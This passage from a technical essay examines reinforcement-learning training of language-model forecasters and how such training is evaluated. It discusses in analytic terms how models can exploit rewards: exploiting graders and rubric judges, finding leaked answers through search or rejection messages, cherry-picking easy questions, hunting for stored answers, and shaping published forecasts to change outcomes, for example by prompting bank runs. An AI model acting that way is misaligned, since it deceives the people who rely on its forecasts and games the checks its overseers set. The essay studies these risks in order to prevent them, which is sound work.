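A second grader is useful because if the model learns a trick that works only on the training grader, the two graders will disagree more often as training goes on. Their high agreement after training suggests that this did not happen here, although both could share a weakness. Reading a sample of newly accepted answers would catch some of the tricks that work on both.

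### Shortcuts through the prompt and search tools

The OpenForesight experiments suggested that a model can learn to copy an answer that the question's wording gives away. News reports published after the answer is known can also leak it. For about 30% of the project's generated test questions, the date the answer became known differed by more than a month from the date the question-writing model had given. If the training questions have similar errors, the project's one-month gap between articles and outcome would not exclude every report of the answer.

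Search tools make the problem worse because the model can learn which queries bring up leaks. *ForecastGym* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting agents, tested the date filters of several search providers, and all of them let through information from after the cutoff. Exa removed every result that it dated after the cutoff but kept undated ones, which made up 61% of its results. A Gemini model using Exa's filtered results got a Brier score of 0.080, far better than the market got with live evidence. A developer who sees a sudden improvement of this size during training should check the search results for leaks.

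Stronger filters reduce the risk of leaks but don't eliminate it. *OracleProto* (2026) checked 10,000 search results that had passed its filter and found that 137, or 1.37%, stated facts from after the cutoff. If leaks were independent, an agent that read 30 results would have about a one in three chance of seeing at least one leak. But leaks probably cluster on certain questions, and not every leaked fact reveals the answer. In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, a second check of saved search results flagged at least one result for 14 of 76 questions, though some flags were mistaken.

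*Do Your Own Research* filters pages in three stages. It blocks prediction-market sites, removes results and lines of text dated after the cutoff, and has a language model judge what remains. When the filter rejects a page, the agent receives a message that gives the leak filter as the reason. If events that happen produce more later news than events that don't, the agent could use this message as evidence for a YES outcome. A developer could check whether rejections predict outcomes, and replace the message with a generic error if they do.

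The same project hides market prices during training, and its researchers also measured how much agents depend on them. When prices were available, every model's score moved toward the crowd's. Removing them worsened the Brier scores of leading general models by 0.055 to 0.075, several times the effect of any training the researchers measured.

Agents with broad access to a computer may also look for the scorer or the stored answers, so developers should keep both out of reach of the agents' tools.

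### Reasoning written to fit a guess

A model can settle on a forecast first and then write an argument for it. If the forecast is rewarded, the update reinforces the argument too. Xu and colleagues note that even a coherent reasoning trace does not guarantee that the conclusion came from the steps before it.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* examined 150 attempts by advanced agents to forecast 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with errors such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes in probability were right about as often as those without. With only 30 questions, the comparison can't rule out a moderate benefit from sound reasoning, but it shows that a few outcomes are weak evidence of how good the reasoning was.

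*Do Your Own Research* includes a clear example, although it presents the trace as evidence of disciplined research. The question was whether Trump would have a diplomatic meeting with Iran by 30 June 2026, with a cutoff of 11 June. The trained model relied on material from 2018 to 2024, and in its notes it treated the 2024 election as undecided. It forecast 0.20, the question resolved NO, and the forecast scored 0.96 out of 1.

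Lee and colleagues suggest having another model judge the reasoning, or asking related questions that a model with real understanding should answer well. For an election forecast, a related question might be whether the candidate will lead in the October polls. They also suggest using hindsight to choose questions about factors that influenced the result. This could create a new leak, because the choice of questions may hint at how the election ended.

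The rubric reward described earlier scores search, evidence, inference, probabilities and record-keeping from 0 to 1 each. Fabricated facts, leaked outcomes or invalid probabilities set the reward to −1, whatever the other scores. The judge has no access to the outcome, so it can't score an argument higher merely because the forecast came true.

However, the model may learn to write whatever the judge scores highly. After this training, the models wrote longer reasoning and divided their research into more segments. The researchers interpret this as more focused work, but a judge that gives long explanations higher scores could produce the same change. It is somewhat reassuring that the Brier score on 229 ForecastBench questions improved from 0.192 to 0.151 with PPO and to 0.176 with GRPO, even though the reward never used real outcomes.

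### When the model can choose its questions

Under the negative Brier score, an honest forecast scores −0.25 on average for an event with a 50% chance and −0.0475 for one with a 95% chance. If the model can choose which events to forecast, or skip questions without penalty, it can raise its average score by choosing nearly certain ones. The scoring rule is still proper, since it rewards honesty about each chosen event, but the model gets less practice at difficult forecasts.

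The simplest repair is to assign the questions. *Do Your Own Research* also leaves out questions for which the market price at the cutoff was below 10% or above 90%. If the model has to choose, the code can subtract the score of a benchmark forecast m, which makes the expected reward

(m − p)² − (r − p)²

If the model is rewarded for beating a benchmark forecast, an event that the benchmark already forecasts correctly earns at most 0, however certain the event is. The model gains only by finding events where the benchmark is wrong and the model can do better. The model should choose events before it learns their outcomes, and the benchmark forecast must be made at the same time as the model's, or the model could gain just by having newer information.

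### What guardrails cost

Every penalty or bonus gives the model another number to optimize. *SAAS* (2026), a study of question-answering agents that search the web, tested a fixed penalty for each search call. The agent searched much less, even when it needed to, and its accuracy fell below that of an agent rewarded only for its answers. Training collapsed around step 250. The fixed penalty worked poorly partly because the agent could answer more questions from memory as training went on, so the right amount of searching kept changing.

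Less searching is not always a bad sign. The agent in *Do Your Own Research* went from 3.8 search attempts per question to 2.25 without any such penalty, and its forecasts improved. The environment allowed only three searches, so some of the earlier attempts were over the limit.

Rewarding searches has the opposite risk, since an agent can collect the bonus by making pointless calls. *LexiHorizon* (2026) therefore caps the bonus and gives it only if the final answer earns some reward. This works for questions with a right answer, but a similar condition can distort a probability forecast. Suppose the code gives a search bonus of 0.05 only when the Brier score is below 0.1. If an event has a 60% chance, an honest forecast of 0.6 never earns the bonus. A forecast of 0.69 earns it whenever the event happens, which adds 0.03 to the expected reward and raises the expected Brier score by only 0.008.

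A bonus for good explanations can also encourage exaggerated forecasts. Reporting 0.9 instead of an honest 0.7 lowers the reward by 0.04 on average. If the judge gives 0.05 more to explanations that sound decisive, the exaggerated forecast gets a higher total reward.

Ye and colleagues give a condition under which a penalty leaves the best forecasts unchanged. Their format penalty is zero for a valid response and negative otherwise, so the total reward can't exceed the best possible forecasting reward. The condition is that some version of the model can earn that best reward while passing every format check. Any version that maximizes the total reward must then do both. A rule that the forecast must be a readable number easily meets this condition, but a length limit doesn't if the best forecasts need more research than the limit allows.

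## When a prediction changes its own outcome

In the proof that the Brier score is proper, the true probability p stays the same whatever the model reports. This is a safe assumption for rain or for an event that is already over, but it can fail when people read a forecast and act on it. If a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of a high chance of a bank run, some customers will withdraw their money, which makes the run more likely. A forecast that a candidate is almost certain to win an election can have the opposite effect, because some supporters may stay at home. Researchers call a forecast's influence on its own outcome performative prediction. When it occurs, a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees that an honest report earns the highest expected reward.

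### When the honest report scores worst

Suppose that publishing a report r gives an event the probability

f(r) = 0.2 + 0.6r

If the model reports 0.9, the event has a 74% chance of happening, and if it reports 0.1, the chance is 26%. Only a report of 0.5 is still correct after people have read it. Such a report is a fixed point, meaning that f(r) = r.

The expected Brier loss is f(r)(1 − r)² + (1 − f(r))r², which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.2r(1 − r).

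| Report | Probability after publication | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The only accurate report has the highest loss. A report of 0 is off by 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the loss, but it lowers the unavoidable part, f(r)(1 − f(r)), from 0.25 to 0.16. The rule therefore rewards a false report that makes the outcome more predictable.

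The log score doesn't solve the problem. Its unlimited penalty rules out reports of 0 and 1, but the reports with the highest expected score are about 0.17 and 0.83, which lead to actual probabilities of about 0.30 and 0.70.

Weaker influence causes smaller errors. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a formula for the best-scoring report under the Brier score when the probability drifts toward the forecast. If an event would have a 70% chance without the forecast, and the forecast counts for a fifth of the final probability, the best report is 77% and the actual probability becomes 71%. Once the forecast counts for more than half, the best report is always 0% or 100%.

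Chan also models elections in which confident forecasts make the result less certain. For a candidate who would otherwise have an 80% chance, the fixed point is 0.73. However, a report of 0.68 gets a better expected Brier score and leaves the candidate with a 76% chance. The forecasting model scores better by understating its confidence because a bolder forecast would make the race closer and harder to predict.

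### How far the best report is from the truth

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) treats fixed points as the standard of honesty, because readers can rely on a forecast that is still right after they have read it. A fixed point exists if f is continuous. It is unique if the slope of f is always below some limit smaller than 1, so that changing the report always moves the probability by less than the report changed.

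Their bank-run example has three fixed points. The probability of a run after a report of r is

f(r) = r − 1.5(r − 0.1)(r − 0.6)(r − 0.9)

so reports of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all come true as stated. The first and last each have an expected Brier loss of 0.09. But if the model reports that a run is certain, the chance of a run becomes about 95% and the loss falls to 0.054, the lowest of any report. A model trained to maximize this reward would learn to cause bank runs.

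The convex curve G from the section on scoring rules shows why honest reports are rarely optimal. As the report r changes, the expected reward changes at the rate

f′(r)G′(r) + (f(r) − r)G″(r)

The first term is the gain from influencing the event, and the second pushes the report toward the actual probability. The second term is zero at a fixed point, so an honest report strictly between 0 and 1 can be the best one only if f′ or G′ is also zero there. For the Brier score, G′ is zero only at 0.5, but this doesn't guarantee that 0.5 is the best report, since it was the worst one in the opening example. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best report for a randomly drawn smooth influence function has zero probability of being such a fixed point.

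Setting the rate to zero gives the size of the error at any best report strictly between 0 and 1:

r − f(r) = f′(r)G′(r)/G″(r)

For the Brier score, the error is f′(r)(r − 0.5), which is at most half the slope of f. For the log score, it is at most about 0.22 times the slope. If a 10-point change in the forecast moves the real probability by one point, the best report is off by at most 5 points under the Brier score and about 2 under the log score. This should be a minor concern for forecasts with few readers, but it is more serious for a central bank's inflation forecast or a model that many investors follow.

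Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random influence functions for questions with five possible outcomes. The best report under the Brier score differed from the resulting probabilities by 0.10 on average (the square root of the summed squared errors). The error can therefore be substantial, but the functions were linear and artificial, so we can't infer its size for real forecasts.

### Scoring rules that shrink the error

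For yes/no events, a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a curve G with a small enough ratio of G′ to G″. For example, G(r) = e^(30r) limits the error to one thirtieth of the slope of f. If f(r) = 0.2 + 0.6r, the best report is 0.55 and the actual probability is 0.53.

Such a tight limit requires a very uneven reward. With this curve, a small error near 75% is penalized about three million times as heavily as an equal error near 25%. A model trained on it would learn almost nothing about low probabilities, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with a similarly tight limit has the same kind of imbalance. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given strength of influence.

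A scoring rule that makes a model almost perfectly honest may still favour some fixed points over others. In the bank example, G(r) = e^(30r) favours a report slightly above 0.9, while its mirror image, e^(−30r), favours one slightly below 0.1. A designer who knows which outcome would be harmful could choose G accordingly.

Chan considers penalizing inaccurate reports after an audit. If the reward also includes a strictly proper score, no finite penalty makes the honest report optimal, except when the probability is 0.5. A tiny misreport adds almost nothing to the expected penalty, but the gain from influencing the outcome grows in proportion to the misreport's size. A reward equal to a constant minus the penalty would work in theory, but the auditor would have to know the true probability. Training on outcomes is useful because nobody knows that probability.

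### Which training set-ups reward influence

The calculations so far assume that training finds the report with the highest expected reward, including the report's effect on the event. A training method can instead hold each outcome fixed when differentiating the score, which moves the report toward that outcome. The average update then has the same sign as f(r) − r and is zero at a fixed point.

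If a developer repeatedly retrains a model to match the latest observed frequency, and f(r) is again 0.2 + 0.6r, the reports approach 0.5. A first report of 0.9 produces a frequency of 0.74, which becomes the next report and produces 0.64, then 0.59. In the bank example, a model that starts below 0.6 ends at 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. Its forecasts end up matching the observed frequency either way, but the starting point determines whether the bank is likely to survive.

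Ordinary policy gradients instead reinforce the reports that received the most reward, including reward gained by changing the event. Oesterheld and colleagues note that such methods therefore lead to the reports that gain the most from influencing the event.

| Set-up | Can the report affect the outcome? | What training favours |
|---|---|---|
| Replaying past events | No | The true probability |
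| Live forecasts that nobody acts on | No | The true probability |
| Published forecasts, with the outcome held fixed in the gradient | Yes | A fixed point |
| Published forecasts, with a policy gradient on each report's own outcome | Yes | The report that gains most from influence |

Most of the language models described earlier trained on past events, which their predictions could not change. Training on live events is equally safe as long as nobody acts on the forecasts before the events resolve.

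Selecting between models can still reward influence. Suppose a developer publishes forecasts from two versions of a model and keeps the one with the better average score. If f(r) = 0.2 + 0.6r, the version that always reports 0 beats the version that always reports 0.5, even if neither was trained on live outcomes. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists this kind of selection among several routes to performative prediction. Another is a model that searches possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score. Training on historical data removes the reward for influence, because forecasts can't change past events, but such a model might behave well in training and still exploit its influence once people read its forecasts.

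*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* points out that training data becomes less relevant as the world changes, so developers usually keep collecting data after deployment. If a forecaster is widely read, this new data includes the effects of its own forecasts.

### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a way to train on live events without rewarding influence. They were concerned with oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, and with the risk that a very capable one would manipulate its users through its answers. In their design, the system hides a small random share of the answers from everyone. An automated judge waits for the outcomes and scores these hidden answers. When people do read an answer, the reward is 0 whatever happens. If E is 1 for a hidden answer and 0 otherwise, the reward is

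R = E × S(r, y)

A model that is rewarded only for forecasts nobody reads can gain nothing by influencing readers. It does best by reporting the probability of the event given that nobody reads the forecast. In practice, a developer can withhold a random sample of live forecasts and train only on those, an approach summarized in the title of a post by Dai (2019), *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*.

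Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was hidden, the companies' profits ranged from 0 to 25. If it was published, a company's profit was 70% of what it would have been with the forecast hidden, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. For a company that would earn 6 if the forecast was hidden, the network learned to forecast 6, but publishing this raised the profit to 7.8. The only published forecast that would have come true for this company was 10.5, the fixed point.

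The method's main drawback is that its forecasts describe what would happen if nobody read them, but people do read them. For a warning, that may be what people want, since it tells them what will happen if they do nothing. But an investor who wants to know next year's actual profit would be misled.

The method also yields few outcomes. If a developer hides 1% of 10,000 forecasts, only 100 can train the model, fewer than the roughly 340 needed to tell a report of 0.7 from one of 0.8. People also can't use the hidden forecasts. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the world model the system uses for planning, so people can read every real answer. The answers then depend on how well that model represents a world where no one reads them.

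Hidden forecasts are free of influence only if several conditions hold. The judge must be able to settle the question without human help and must not be open to manipulation. Nobody may replace a hidden answer by asking another copy of the model, because people would then read the second answer, which could affect the outcome used to score the first. For language models, developers must therefore withhold all the rollouts on a question, not just the ones used for training. Other developers' forecasts can cause the same problem, and *Underspecification of Oracle AI* lists interactions between several oracles among the factors that determine whether the method is safe.

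A developer doesn't need to hide forecasts when publishing them wouldn't change the best answer. The developer could therefore keep ordinary live training for questions about the weather and hide forecasts only for questions about bank runs.

### Forecasts conditional on an action

A forecast usually affects events by changing what someone decides to do. If the model gives a separate forecast for each possible decision, its influence on the decision does not make any of these forecasts wrong. For example, it could give one forecast of inflation if the central bank raises interest rates and another if it does not. The descriptions of the decisions have to be detailed, because if one says only "raises interest rates", the forecast could still affect the size of the increase.

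However, only the forecast for the chosen action receives a score, which creates a new incentive to mislead. Hudson repeats an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). A decision maker wants a project to succeed and can choose action A, with a 50% chance of success, or action B, with a 25% chance. The model receives the log score. If it reports both chances honestly, the decision maker chooses A and the expected score is −0.69. If it reports only 20% for A, the decision maker chooses B, and the expected score rises to −0.56 because B's outcome is easier to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this when one model advises someone who always takes the action that looks best.

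Chen and colleagues showed in 2011 that choosing actions partly at random can restore the incentive to predict honestly, if every action has some known chance of being chosen. The decision maker must then be willing to take terrible actions occasionally. Making these actions very rare reduces the harm, but training then needs far more data to learn about them.

### Scoring predictors against each other

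Hudson's solution is to ask at least two predictors and reward each one with its own score minus the average score of the others. The rewards add up to zero, so a predictor gains nothing by making the world more predictable if that raises everyone's score equally.

In the example above, suppose two predictors both report 20% for action A. The decision maker chooses B and both predictors earn 0. If one predictor switches to the honest 50%, a decision maker who believes the more favourable forecast for each action chooses A. On average, the honest predictor then earns 0.22 and the other loses 0.22. Each predictor therefore has a reason to correct the other's false report. Hudson proves that the decision maker ends up with the best action in every equilibrium, and that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike and all predictors alike, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

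The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities. If they share a mistaken belief, none of them can gain by correcting it. Predictors also have little incentive to be accurate about actions that nobody takes, although a wild exaggeration would give another predictor a chance to gain. Finally, the decision maker must commit to the rule for combining conflicting forecasts.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, in which the training gradient included the effect of forecasts on the decision. Under ordinary scoring, the model became more accurate about the actions taken but much less accurate across all actions, and the decision maker's results stopped improving early. Under zero-sum scoring, accuracy and results both kept improving. In a second experiment, zero-sum training between two differing forecasts from the same model also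 corrected manipulation the model had already learned, and did so faster and more completely than removing the effect on decisions from the gradient. Hudson had not yet tried the method on real-world data.

Hudson's score resembles training that compares rollouts on the same question, and it is identical to the leave-one-out advantage (RLOO) when all the rollouts share one outcome. Suppose two rollouts report 0 and 0.5, the developer publishes one of them at random, and publishing a report of r makes the event's probability 0.2 + 0.6r. The event's average probability is then 0.35, so the expected Brier loss is 0.35 for the report of 0 and 0.25 for the report of 0.5. The comparison therefore favours 0.5, the honest report. If each report instead went to a separate audience and was scored on that audience's outcome, the expected losses would be 0.20 and 0.25, and training would favour the false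 report of 0. Hudson's proofs concern forecasts conditional on actions, so they don't guarantee that a shared outcome removes the incentive to misreport in every published forecast.

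## Measuring whether the training worked

A rising training reward shows only that the model scores better on the questions it was trained on. To find out whether it forecasts better, the developer has to test it on later questions and compare it with forecasting methods that use fewer resources.

### Setting up the test

Every test question should have a forecast date after the last training question resolved. Turtel and colleagues (2025) followed this rule for their 1,265 Polymarket questions. The developer should also save the evidence and give every model the same text, because a second search may return different articles. With fixed evidence, any difference in the scores comes from how the models use what they read. Testing whether a model has become better at searching requires a separate run in which each model searches for itself. The developer should choose training settings on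 a validation set and use the test set only at the end. Otherwise, the reported score will partly reflect settings that happened to suit the test questions.

Models should answer the same questions, and the developer should analyse the difference between their losses on each question. Turtel and colleagues' best system had a Brier score of 0.190, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.178 to 0.203. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202, which is inside that interval. If the two had answered separate sets of questions, with similar intervals, the difference would have been only about 1.3 standard errors. But a surprising outcome tends to raise both models' losses, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels most of the variation they share. The paired difference was statistically significant at the 5% level.

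Related questions make such a result less certain. One of the test questions asked whether the highest temperature in London on 16 February would be 37 or 38°F. If the set also contains questions about the neighbouring ranges, one weather forecast decides them all. For questions in groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between the loss differences within a group, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

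1 + (m − 1)ρ

With groups of five questions about the same event and a correlation of 0.3 within each group, the variance grows by a factor of 2.2 and the standard error by almost half. A difference of 2 standard errors then shrinks to 1.35 and is no longer significant. Turtel and colleagues do not describe any adjustment for this. A simple adjustment is to draw whole events at random with replacement, keeping all of each event's questions, and recompute the difference a few thousand times. The middle 95% of those differences gives the 95% confidence interval.

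### What the Brier score is made of

Suppose a test has 100 questions and 40 of the events happen. Group the forecasts by the probability reported. If w_k is the share of forecasts with report r_k, o_k is how often those events happened, and ō is the overall frequency, then

Brier score = Σ w_k (r_k − o_k)² − Σ w_k (o_k − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second measures discrimination, which lowers the score. The last term is the uncertainty of the questions. It is the same for every forecaster, and here it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

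Model A assigns a probability of 80% to 40 events, of which 28 happen, and 20% to the other 60, of which 12 happen. Model B assigns 95% to 40 events, of which 34 happen, and 5% to the other 60, of which 6 happen.

| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0 |
| Model A | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.184 | 0.04 |
| Model B | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.111 | 0.07 |

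A developer who ranked the three by ECE would put them in exactly the wrong order. The constant forecast would come first with a perfect ECE, although it has the worst Brier score, and Model B would come last, although it has the best Brier score.

ECE also depends on the number of test questions. With 293 questions spread evenly over ten bins, each bin has about 29 outcomes, and the observed frequencies will differ from the true ones by chance. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have an ECE of about 0.06. With 1,265 questions, the figure falls to about 0.03. Small differences in ECE between models on a few hundred questions are therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated than another.

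Brier scores from different test sets are not comparable because the uncertainty term depends on the questions. A score of 0.19 is good if half the events happen, since always forecasting 50% would score 0.25. If only 20% happen, 0.19 is worse than the 0.16 from always forecasting 20%.

### Mantic's test and its baselines

The base rate is the first baseline to beat, and it should come from earlier questions, because a forecaster wouldn't know how often the test questions resolve YES. Mantic used such a baseline in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, March 2026). It tested its models on questions from the second-quarter 2025 Metaculus tournament for AI forecasters and included a forecaster that always answered 18.8%, the share of comparable questions that had resolved YES in the first-quarter tournament.

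The tournament's score is 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Always answering 50% scores 0, and giving every actual outcome 100% scores 100.

| Forecaster | Average score | Typical probability given to what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0 | 50% |
| Always 18.8% | 22.3 | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, untrained | 38.6 | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b, trained | 45.8 | 69% |

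The last column gives the geometric mean that corresponds to each score. The trained model finished slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model in the comparison. It beat the base rate by 23.5 points, but the untrained model already beat it by 16.3.

In Mantic's system, research agents first collect information on a question and summarize it in a prompt, which Mantic stored before training. The forecasting model then describes several scenarios for when the event might happen and gives each a weight. Suppose it gives a 30% weight to a scenario in which the event has a 90% chance of occurring before the deadline, and a 70% weight to one in which the chance is 10%. The system combines these into a forecast of (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.7 × 0.1) = 0.34, or 34%.

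The training questions had the form "Will this event occur before this date?" Each batch had 64 questions, with 8 rollouts per question. Mantic used the Brier score as the reward because it made training more stable, although the tournament uses a logarithmic score. This makes the result a little more convincing, because the model improved on a score it had not been trained on.

The prepared research and the scenario tools mattered at least as much as the training. Without them, training added only 3 points, and the trained model never reached the 38.6 that the untrained model got with them. Mantic added research and tools together, so their separate effects are unknown.

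The test questions come from the second quarter of 2025, but the training questions run from August 2024 to December 2025. The model had not trained on the test questions, but it had trained on later outcomes that may hint at the answers. Mantic also followed the test score during training and mentions no separate validation set, so the choice of when to stop training may have inflated the result. The post gives no confidence intervals.

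Mantic also searched for the best combination of five model forecasts, which consisted of two from the trained model and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. The trained model was useful because its errors differed from those of the others, whereas Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 made similar forecasts. But the company appears to have chosen the combination using the test questions, which exaggerates how well it would do on new ones.

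### Accuracy and trading profit

Turtel and colleagues ran a cleaner test of their 14-billion-parameter model, in which all forecast dates came after the last training outcome. They recorded the market price at the cutoff time for the model's news.

| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions (ReMax) | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Trained on 110,000 questions (ReMax), seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
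| Trained on 110,000 questions (GRPO without normalization) | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Market price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The best system closed about 40% of the gap between the untrained model and the market. Its lead over o1 was significant, but the GRPO model's similar lead was not.

A forecaster with a worse Brier score than the market may still have information that the market price doesn't reflect. Suppose the market prices an event at 50%, the true probability is 60%, and a model predicts 90%. The model overestimates the probability by so much that its expected Brier score is 0.33, against 0.25 for the market. But it is right that the market price is too low, so someone who follows it and spends 51 cents on a share that pays a dollar if the event happens makes 9 cents on average.

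Turtel and colleagues tested for this with simulated bets. For every question, they simulated buying one share on the side the model favoured relative to the market price, and added one cent to the purchase price to cover fees and price movements. The seven-forecast system made $52 on bets that cost $433, and o1 made $39. If the questions were independent, the standard deviation of such a total due to luck would be about $14. So the system's profit is unlikely to be due to chance, but its $13 lead over o1 could be.

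Nearly all the profit came from questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. On these questions, the model's bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. When traders were confident, betting against them did no better than chance. The simulation traded only one share per question, so it did not test whether a real trader could find enough shares on sale at the quoted price.

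### Future-as-Label and the missing base rate

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues tested their trained model on 293 Metaculus questions and on 500 questions generated the same way as the training data. They ran a fixed training schedule and did not use test results to choose a version of the model. They also took the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model to check whether repeated sampling could produce the same gain.

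| Forecaster | Metaculus Brier | Metaculus ECE | Generated Brier | Generated ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Qwen3-32B, median of seven | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, untrained | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

Sampling hardly helped, and a single forecast from the trained model beat a model with seven times as many parameters. On the generated questions, the trained model's expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.06 is close to what a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get by chance on a test of that size.

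The comparison should include a constant forecast at the base rate, because the untrained model did about as badly as always answering 50%. If fewer than 23% of the Metaculus questions resolved YES, a constant forecast at that frequency would beat the trained model's score of 0.179. That is quite possible, since only 18.8% of the questions behind Mantic's baseline resolved YES. The results show a large improvement over the starting model, but not how well the trained model can tell which questions will resolve YES.

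### OpenForecaster and other kinds of question

OpenForecaster8B has to supply the answer as well as its probability, so it is harder for it to score well by giving the same probability every time. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* tested it on 302 questions from May to August 2025. The questions came from five news outlets not used for training, so the model could not benefit from learning one newspaper's habits. Every model received the same five passages from saved news articles.

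The 8-billion-parameter model's advantage over larger models depended on the type of question. It had a better Brier-based score than gpt-oss-120b. It gave the right answer more often than Qwen3-235B but less often than some other large models. On 86 questions from the FutureX benchmark, it was the most accurate model tested, though with so few questions the margin of error is about 10 percentage points. On 449 yes/no questions from Metaculus, it did better than DeepSeek-R1 but much worse than gpt-oss-120b.

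The researchers also tried a version that first learned to imitate the reasoning of another model, Grok-3-mini, and then went through the same reinforcement learning. It was more accurate and almost perfectly calibrated. Here too, however, the better-calibrated model had the worse Brier-based score, which reflects both accuracy and calibration, though only slightly.

Training on forecasting questions also improved the model's calibration when it answered without search on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and on MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, which test knowledge and reasoning across academic subjects. This makes it unlikely that training only taught the frequencies of news events. But an overconfident model can improve its calibration by lowering every confidence by the same amount, which wouldn't help a user decide which answers to trust. Comparing AUROC before and after training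 would show whether the model got better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

The evidence on consistency is mixed. The paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19% on two measures of contradiction between forecasts, but the detailed results in its appendix give 15% and 4%. In the appendix, the trained model was also worse than the original at making the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1.

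### Standing against experts and markets in late 2026

When Metaculus (2026) launched its FutureEval benchmark in February, it projected that AI systems would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. On some measures, the gap closed faster than projected. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI forecasters. The numbers below are the AI team's average points per question relative to the professionals.

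| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference has a p-value of 0.935, so the professionals' lead could easily be luck. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the true gap between the teams could still be around 6 points in either direction. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system.

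ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides similar evidence. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms. However, the human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to extrapolate statistically to compare them with systems that answered later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to comparing current AI systems with two-year-old human forecasts. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human forecasters, but the institute itself lists the old baseline as a limitation and planned a new round for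 autumn 2026.

Market prices are a harder standard. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench, compared entrants with the market prices they had received along with the questions. By 11 August, 442 had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median did not beat the price either, so matching them on these questions does not show that a model beats the market.

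In September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and two others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. A forecaster who works with one of the competing companies wrote in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such tournaments are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general models only about six months behind specialized systems. It added that experts still expected the best humans to do better on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market.

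### How much of the gain comes from the reward

Few of these standings are evidence that outcome-based rewards work. Cassi's system generates search queries, filters the results and combines forecasts from several models. Mantic beat the Metaculus community and most professionals in the autumn 2025 Cup without any forecasting-specific training. Torchcast, whose entries led ForecastBench's preliminary table in July, uses models it trained itself alongside commercial ones, so its rank does not show how much the training added.

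The controlled studies give better evidence that training helps. In Mantic's test, the model, research and tools were the same before and after, so the 7.2-point gain can be attributed to training, unless the overlap in dates affected it. In the 2025 study by Turtel and colleagues, training on 10,000 questions lowered the Brier score by 0.016. The score fell a further 0.009 with ten times as much new data and the combination of seven forecasts, but the study did not test these two changes separately. The GRPO model got almost the same score, and the paper doesn't describe it as an ensemble, so the extra data may account for most of the further drop. In AlphaBet's experiments with exchanged evidence, better reporting produced a larger gain than better searching.

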